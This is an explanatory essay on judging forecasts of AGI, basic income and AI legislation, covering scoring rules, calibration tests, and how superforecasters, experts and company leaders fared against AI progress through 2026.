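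The expected logarithmic penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain gap between forecast and outcome looks just as reasonable but lacks it, as the expected penalties for someone who believes 20% show:

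| Reported probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Under the plain gap, this person does best by reporting 0%. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old forecasts, notes that some past studies did not use a proper rule. A contest that rewards only first place causes a similar problem even with a proper rule, because a forecaster in the middle of the field may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating.

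### Scoring a rare event

The two proper rules differ most on unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives a basic income law 1% and another gives it 5%:

| | 1% forecast | 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if the law passes | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic, if the law passes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Brier, if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Logarithmic, if it does not | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If the law passes, the two forecasts get almost equally bad Brier scores, although one forecaster thought the law five times as likely as the other did. The logarithmic penalties differ by 1.6, and e^1.6 is about 5, which is the likelihood ratio that the law's passage gives in favour of the forecaster who said 5%.

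If 5 of 100 unlikely events happen, the average Brier score is 0.0491 for someone who always said 1% and 0.0475 for someone who always said 5%, a difference of 3%. Their logarithmic scores are 0.240 and 0.199, a difference of 21%. The logarithmic score is therefore better for comparing forecasts of unlikely events. However, a single forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so an organiser should set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%, before anyone answers.

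### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. Suppose 20 of 100 bills become law. One forecaster gives every bill a 20% chance and is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Another gives 10% to 80 bills, of which 8 pass, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 pass. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.12, because they can tell likely bills from unlikely ones. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, calls a calibrated forecaster who cannot do this a "fence sitter".

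A score also needs a baseline. In a Metaculus tournament on AI in 2018 and 2019, forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). That is much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, but if about 18% of the events happened, answering 18% to every question would also have scored about 0.146. Good baselines are therefore the past frequency, a forecast of no change, or a forecast that the current trend continues.

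### How many outcomes a test needs

Low probabilities are the hardest to check, because most of the evidence consists of events that don't happen. Suppose a forecaster has given 5% to a series of unrelated events, none of which has happened, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 10%. If the critic is right, the chance of seeing no events in n questions is 0.9^n. Statisticians usually rule out a hypothesis when it gives the data a chance below 5%:

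0.9^28 ≈ 5.2%, and 0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%

Ruling out a true rate of 10% therefore takes 29 independent questions. Telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2% in the same way takes 149.

These are minimums, and they depend on luck. Even if a forecaster's 5% events really do happen one time in twenty, there is only a 23% chance that none of 29 will happen. A fairer test allows for some events and is large enough that a calibrated forecaster passes it four times in five:

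| Stated probability | Rate to rule out | Questions needed if no event happens | Questions needed for the fairer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 9 | About 120 |
| 5% | 10% | 29 | About 180 |
| 1% | 2% | 149 | About 1,000 |

Whether AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is only one outcome. If one forecaster said 5% and another said 50%, and AGI doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio favours the first by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which is weak evidence. If AGI does arrive, the ratio favours the second by 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10, which is good evidence about their views on AGI. Neither result would show whether the first forecaster's other 5% forecasts come true one time in twenty.

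Ten forecasts aren't enough to check calibration either. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores in mid-August. AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matched a ten-year-old at Pokémon and probably made a simple visual novel. She judged that it had also, in spirit, written a publishable mathematics paper. Three more tasks were close or unclear. If AI does all three, the total will be seven, and a calibrated forecaster would see seven or more about 11% of the time. Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but ten forecasts are too few to confirm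 that.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before any outcomes are known. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. A forecaster whose long-range figure is far from the one this formula gives should be able to explain why the yearly chance changes. An event that includes another must also be at least as likely as the one it includes. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% to world output growing by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but 3% to the same thing by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

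### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

Those superforecasters were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 short-run questions that have closed. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI then did:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
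|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

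However, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

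More recent panels have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In one LEAP survey, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

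### Two records where the misses went both ways

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had closed. Most questions had numerical answers, so each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values. The true value fell at some percentile of that distribution. If the forecasts were calibrated, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

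The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were well calibrated overall, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These opposite errors cancelled out in the total, so a forecaster who looks well calibrated overall can still be biased on the subject a reader cares about. The forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance. Prieto warns that some of the questions had little to do with AI. For example, the computing questions were largely about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

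The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

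| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
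| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The 80% ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench were slightly too wide, while those for revenue were much too narrow. But all 111 people who gave a range for revenue were forecasting the same number, so the 58% shows that many of them made the same mistake on one question, rather than many independent mistakes.

This group forecast benchmarks much better than the XPT forecasters did. It had more recent data and only a year to forecast, and many of its members followed AI closely. Even so, it underestimated revenue by almost half. Respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

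Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% each time.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

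Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the main groups of forecasters, including himself:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April |
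| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

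Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were closer than the researchers in the table, since their median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

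Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds.

Company leaders look much worse under a different way of counting. By August 2026, the anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five high-profile public predictions and marked four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd counts it as slightly early. Both rules are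 reasonable, but the ledger's is the one that applies to a question with a fixed deadline, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. However, five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and their calibration can't be tested because they were made without probabilities.

*AI 2027*, the most aggressive forecast, did surprisingly well. The AI Futures Project published it in 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026 the group estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an event predicted for 24 months after publication would happen after 32.

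The group graded its own predictions and dropped some older ones from this round. It also admitted clear misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had not moved. The 70% to 90% figure is an average of measures the group chose, so it is good evidence that the scenario's technical trends were roughly right but much weaker evidence about its politics.

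### Capabilities ran ahead, but the economy mostly did not

Most of these underestimates are about what AI systems can do or how much money their makers earn. Forecasts of wider effects were about right or too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest's respondents expected three times as much public concern as there was.

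In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania draws the same distinction. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, and asks why economic growth and job losses have not followed.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. He was too early about the technology and wrong about its effect on jobs. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), he said that around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval. But cheaper reading led hospitals to do more scans, and radiologists turned out to do much more than read them.

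The underestimates are a reason to raise a low forecast of AGI. They are a much weaker reason to raise a forecast of basic income, because most routes to it depend on job losses or a vote in a legislature, and neither has come faster than expected.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

People disagree about whether a group of forecasters that beats another on benchmark questions for two years deserves more trust when it forecasts AGI by 2030 or a basic income law.

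Good short-run forecasters use base rates, avoid extreme claims without evidence and notice when a trend has changed, and these habits should help over longer periods too. There is also some direct evidence. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range. A short-run advantage on a subject therefore suggests, but does not prove, a longer-run advantage on the same subject.

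The study was a minor part of a larger project, with small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to think. It was also limited to slow-moving events, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Only two of about 195 countries, or about 1%, have adopted a basic income in that time, so even this favourable test leaves out events that rare. AGI isn't a slow-moving variable with a known rate.

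Prieto found no sign that forecasts did worse on questions about two years from closing than on those less than a year away. The blogger niplav found almost no correlation on two forecasting sites between how long a question ran and how accurate its forecasts were, but this compares different questions, and people probably write long-running questions about things that change slowly. Forecasts made long before a question closed were generally less accurate than later ones, which is more relevant to AGI.

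However, short-run accuracy has not yet shown which long-run view is right. In the XPT, it was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later, and the small difference could easily be chance. Two people can make the same forecast of next year's test scores and disagree about what a high score means.

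Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines correctly predicted that growth in computing power would drive progress, and that most of the challenges to its assumptions proved wrong. But it considers the model's central date for AGI, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. That judgment could be wrong, since AGI has not arrived and LEAP's median expert still expects it in 2050. People who agree that the model's assumptions were good now disagree by decades about its conclusion.

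How much a forecaster's record on AI trends should count depends, like the weight of the base rate, on whether AGI lies further along trends that forecasters can already measure. If it does, the people who have predicted those trends best should get more weight; otherwise, their record matters much less. For forecasts of a basic income, a record on bills, referendums and emergency payments is far more relevant than one on benchmark questions, which is close to useless as a test.

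The XPT asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports a median of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from AI experts, though only five AI experts answered. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 5%. If the benchmark results justify giving the experts three-quarters of the weight, the average is 7%. Choosing between the groups therefore matters less than the possibility that both were too low. Their forecasts date from October 2022, before ChatGPT.

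### Shared errors and overcorrection

The four AI outcomes in the XPT are evidence that experts understood AI better than superforecasters, with a combined likelihood ratio of probably around 3 or 4. Dividing the experts' probability of each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of these, about 65. But most of the surprise on all four came from language models improving faster than expected.

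A formula from survey statistics makes the problem clearer. If n questions have an average correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent questions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 30 benchmark questions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, being right about all of them may be only about as much evidence of a forecaster's skill as being right about three independent questions. The same applies to Todd's comparison, because much of it depends on whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue.

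Forecasters who learn that they underestimated progress can easily overcorrect. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before this news and about 10% too high after it. Someone who responded to the XPT by raising every technology forecast would also have made their climate forecasts worse.

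The AI Futures Project illustrates another form of the same risk. In August 2026 it used the 75% pace to help date future milestones. By November it had concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before, so a forecaster who had pushed back every date to match the August figure would soon have had to undo part of the change.

Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how large a correction should be. If the truth was above a group's median on four independent questions out of four, the chance that it will be above the median next time is (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%. If the four questions are so closely related that they count as one, the chance is (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%, and the group should treat its old median as roughly the 33rd percentile of its new forecast. The correction should apply only to questions like the ones the group missed. Cotra, for example, did not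 automatically raise her odds of the extreme outcomes she had also forecast, because she had picked milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

### Using nearer questions as a test

Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking forecasters' accuracy on milestones that are 6 to 24 months away. These are examples for each event, all with a deadline of 31 December 2027:

| Event | Nearer question | Why the answer would be informative |
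|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | Do OpenAI's agents complete at least 60% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours? | The figure was 35% in October 2026. If the length of task they can do doubles every five months, it should reach about 66%; if every ten months, about 50% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | Does any AI model meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on its staff's own tasks? | It tests judgement on ordinary work, which benchmarks mostly miss |
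| Basic income in a large economy | Does a national legislature in one of the 30 countries vote on a funded, regular payment to every adult? | An adoption before 2030 would probably need a vote by then |
| US safety statute | Does the House pass a bill that requires tests and incident reports? | It tests whether the Democratic majority treats the subject as urgent |

The procedure has seven steps:

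1. Choose questions on which the rival views give clearly different answers. If everyone says 90%, the outcome won't separate them.
2. Spread the questions over different causes. Ten coding benchmarks are a worse test than two benchmarks, a revenue figure, an employment figure and a measure of real work.
3. Collect probabilities from each person, and add a no-change forecast and a trend forecast as competitors.
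4. Fix the list and the scoring rule before the first question closes. Dropping questions later, even for good reasons, can flatter the record.
5. Score everyone with the logarithmic rule and a floor of 0.1%, and report how often their 80% ranges held the truth.
6. Report capabilities, economic effects and politics separately, because opposite errors can cancel.
7. Decide in advance how much the results should affect trust in the long-run forecast.

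People most often skip the last step, which can be done with numbers. Suppose the camp that expects AGI soon gives each of two independent milestones a 70% chance, and the camp that expects it late gives each 30%. The early camp's probability that both happen is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the late camp's is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If both do happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of the early camp is about 5.4.

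Now suppose a reader thinks there is only a 50% chance that these milestones have any bearing on when AGI arrives. If they have none, the result is equally likely whichever camp is right about AGI, say 29%, which is midway between the two figures. The ratio becomes:

(0.5 × 49% + 0.5 × 29%) ÷ (0.5 × 9% + 0.5 × 29%) = 39% ÷ 19% ≈ 2.1

Doubt about whether the test is relevant therefore cuts the ratio from 5.4 to 2.1. More milestones of the same kind would not help much. Even if the late camp had been certain that the result would not happen, the ratio could not exceed 3, because half the weight would stay on the possibility that the milestones are irrelevant. Stronger evidence would have to come from milestones closer to AGI, such as AI doing whole jobs in several occupations without supervision.

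## Revising an estimate and judging a published one

A forecaster who gave AGI by the end of 2030 a 50% chance in December 2026 cannot simply repeat that figure until the deadline. Each year without AGI removes one of the years in which it could have arrived. If the chance of arrival is the same in every remaining year, the forecast for December 2027, with three of the four years left, is:

1 − 0.5^(3/4) ≈ 41%

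| Forecast in December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| 80% | 70% | 55% | 33% |

As the deadline approaches without the event happening, low forecasts fall almost in proportion to the time left, while high ones fall slowly at first and then quickly. Someone who still says 50% in December 2027 has therefore in effect raised their estimate, and needs news with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to justify it.

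The constant rate is a simplification. If a forecaster splits the 50% into 5% for 2027, 10% for 2028, 15% for 2029 and 20% for 2030, and 2027 passes without AGI, their figure should fall only to 45/95, or 47%. Forecasts for laws follow a different pattern because bills die when a Congress ends. The forecaster who gave a US safety statute a 29% chance of passing in 2027–28 and, failing that, a 35% chance in 2029–30 started with a 54% chance of passage by the end of 2030. If nothing has passed by January 2029, they should be at 35%.

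### Signposts

A forecaster revises the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the news, but one who chooses the ratio after seeing the news can easily skew it towards the answer they prefer. It is safer to choose signposts (possible future events with a date) in advance and write down how likely each one is if the forecast event is coming and if it isn't.

The table starts from three earlier figures: 21% for AGI on LEAP's definition, 5% for a basic income in one of Metaculus's 30 countries, and 46% for a US safety statute. The first column lowers each figure to account for the passing of 2027. The chances of seeing each signpost are judgements.

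| Event, and forecast for December 2027 without the signpost | Signpost by 31 December 2027 | Chance if the event is coming | Chance if not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030: 16% | An outside evaluator finds that AI completes most multi-week software projects at a company unaided | 70% | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| AGI by the end of 2030: 16% | An outside evaluator finds that AI does over half of a leading company's research | 50% | 15% | 39% | 10% |
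| Basic income before 2030: 3.4% | A government with a majority introduces a funded bill for regular payments to every adult | 50% | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| US safety statute by the end of 2030: 37% | One chamber passes a bill that requires tests and incident reports | 70% | 35% | 54% | 21% |

The two AGI signposts adapt triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose for abandoning the assumptions behind longer timelines. The signposts overlap, so a forecaster who sees both shouldn't multiply their ratios, 2.3 and 3.3. A single ratio of 4 for the pair, also chosen in advance, would give 44%.

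Some news lowers the chance of a statute under one president and raises it under the next. If President Trump vetoed a testing bill in 2027 and Congress failed to override him, a statute before 2029 would become very unlikely. But the bill's passage would also show that both chambers wanted one. If that raised the chance under the next president from 35% to 50%, the overall forecast would be higher after the veto than the 37% in the table.

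Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and maxed out benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify, and people dispute their significance when a system crosses them. A signpost with a likelihood ratio is a weaker commitment, because the forecaster updates a belief without committing to a response. The warning still matters, since a company could meet a signpost's wording by training a model on very similar projects. In that case the forecaster should publish the ratio they had planned, the one they now think is right, and the reason for the change.

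### Revisions that a forecaster can predict

In each row of the table, the average of the last two figures, weighted by the chances of seeing and not seeing the signpost, equals the starting figure. This holds for any consistent forecast. Suppose a forecaster says 20%, but thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's news will raise their estimate to 30% and a 30% chance that it will lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 24%, so they should say 24% now.

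An estimate that falls predictably as its deadline approaches doesn't break this rule, because the event may happen first and raise the estimate to 100%. A forecaster whose estimate is 50% in December 2026 has a 16% chance of being at 100% a year later and an 84% chance of being at 41%, so the average is still 50%.

Forecasts of AGI have repeatedly moved closer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in October he said two to three years, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range fell from seven and a half years in December to two and a half in October. At that pace it would reach zero around March 2027. If he expects the revisions to continue that way, he should already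 be forecasting AGI by about then; otherwise, his past revisions give him no reason to shorten his estimate further.

For several reasons, a run of revisions in one direction is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks:

- If AGI does arrive in 2029, every good forecaster's probability has to climb to 100% on the way. Rising forecasts are what calibrated people would produce in that world. Even if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time.
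- The rule applies to probabilities and to average dates, but not to medians. Someone who gives 60% to AGI in 2030 and 40% to 2060 has a median of 2030. If they learn next year which is right, their median can only stay where it is or move later.
- A crowd's forecast can be predictable when its members aren't making any mistake that they could see, because some of them haven't returned to the question. A reader who spots this should adjust their own figure.
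- The speaker may have changed the definition or be trying to influence people. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes a January definition that included inventing theories on the level of general relativity, and physical skill as well. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI seriously.

Forecasters can also reverse their revisions. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. Within months he was moving his forecasts earlier again, so extrapolating from his first revision would have pointed in the wrong direction.

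### Coherence checks

A reader can find some errors in a set of forecasts without knowing anything about AI. These checks apply to forecasts from one person at one time:

| Rule | Forecasts that break it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A later deadline cannot be less probable | AGI by the end of 2030, 40%; by the end of 2035, 35% | Raise the later figure to at least 40%, or lower the earlier one |
| A stricter definition cannot be more probable | AI that matches typical people, 30%; AI that matches typical people and great scientists, 35% | Make the first figure at least as high as the second |
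| Conditional forecasts must add up | AGI by 2030, 40%; basic income by 2035, 25% with AGI, 3% without it and 20% overall | Change the overall figure to 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 3% ≈ 12%, or change one of the others |

An overall probability always lies between the two conditional ones. In the last row, an overall probability of 20% and the two conditional figures together imply a 77% chance of AGI.

The same arithmetic can show that different people's statements conflict. Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which matches typical people, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including great scientific discoveries. In December 2025 he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's January definition is at least as demanding as full AGI, and in October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Subtracting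 Legg's gap from those dates puts minimal AGI between 2022 and 2026. But in September 2026 Legg called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, so a reader who accepts Legg's gap and judgement can't also accept Hassabis's date under the January definition.

### How much precision a decision needs

If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. Forecasts of 6% and 90% therefore lead to the same action, while forecasts of 4% and 6% lead to different ones. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 10%.

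These invented decisions use the ranges of probability that the evidence for each event supported:

| Decision | Costs | Threshold | Range of forecasts | Does the range settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government builds a team to test advanced AI | Costs 1; prevents a loss of 20 if AGI comes by the end of 2030 | 5% | 6% to 55% | Yes, build it |
| A worker stops saving for old age because a basic income is coming | Gains 1 if it comes; loses 4 if it doesn't | 80% | 1% to 11% | Yes, keep saving |
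| A company prepares early for a US safety statute | Costs $2 million; saves $5 million if the law passes | 40% | 38% to 54% | No |

Only the company has a reason to pay for a better forecast. At a 46% probability, preparing costs $2 million, and not preparing has an expected cost of $2.3 million. With a perfect forecast, the company would prepare only when the law was coming, at an expected cost of 0.46 × $2 million, or $0.92 million. That is about $1.1 million less than the cost of preparing without the forecast, so no forecast is worth more than that to the company.

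This reasoning becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is one in a million, and almost any precaution passes. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the common argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones, and premature rules can favour large companies over small ones. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so planners tend to give them too little weight.

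### Scenarios or numbers

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They recommend treating early AGI the way defence planners treat a conflict over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Those planners choose contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation.

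Planners can then separate actions that are useful in every scenario from those that depend on when AGI arrives. Governments benefit from staff who can evaluate AI systems whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the next year or two make sense mainly if AGI is near, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense mainly if it isn't. The report proposes that demonstrated capabilities trigger security measures and that observed job losses trigger help for workers. It adds that governments have to create the benefit and retraining systems years earlier for that help to be available.

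The state of the field supports this advice. The report rates trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as robust signals, but gives specific timeline predictions its lowest rating. It also explains that officials have often ignored forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters can help by giving separate probabilities for each policy, such as the probability of AGI by 2030 with and without a limit on new data centres.

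But planners who use scenarios still need numbers. Calling a scenario "plausible" is itself a judgement of probability, and without a figure the word can cover both a one-in-five event and a one-in-ten-thousand one. A planner with a limited budget must also choose between scenarios, and the company in the table can't decide without knowing whether the probability is above or below 40%. Probabilities, unlike a list of scenarios, can be scored later. The report itself sets a numerical trigger for reconsidering longer timelines, which is AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners can reasonably use scenarios to decide what to prepare for, and probabilities to divide money between preparations and to notice when they were wrong.

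### Auditing a published figure

Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong with someone else's forecast:

| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Definition | What has to happen, and who decides whether it has? |
| Deadline | On which day does the question close, and must confirmation come by then? |
| Base rate | What would the figure be before any evidence about this case? |
| Evidence | What does the speaker know, and how much more likely is it if the event is coming? |
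| Method | Did the figure come from a model, a survey, a market or one person's judgement? |
| Record | How well have the speaker's earlier forecasts done? |
| Interests | What does the speaker gain if people believe the figure? |

On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes him as one of the field's steadiest forecasters, and his earlier statements support that:

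| Date | Legg's forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| December 2011 | Unchanged, as a skewed curve with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028 |
| 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years later |
| September 2026 | Still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |

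Legg's definition is clearer than most. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines minimal AGI as a system that can do every kind of mental task an ordinary person can usually do. He would test it in two phases. First, the system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which testers know how typical people perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to the system spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and the system qualifies if they find none.

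This bar is lower than LEAP's in that it requires typical ability, not that of the best tenth of professionals, and sets no limit on cost. But it allows no failures, while LEAP's allows failure on a tenth of tasks. Legg also leaves open who would choose the tasks and the team. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose a way to evaluate systems on them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework in March, along with a public competition to build the tests, so no agreed set existed then.

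The meaning of the 65% depends heavily on the deadline. Read literally, "before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027, 13 months after the statement. If the two-month search has to finish by then, the system must exist by about the end of October. Legg's older "by 2028" seems to include 2028 itself, since he joked in Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. At a constant rate, his September forecast of 50% by the end of 2028 implies, as of late November, about 28% by the end of 2027. Going from 28% to 65% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.7. If he meant the end of 2028 both times, the ratio is only 2.1. Anyone quoting the 65% should find out which deadline he meant.

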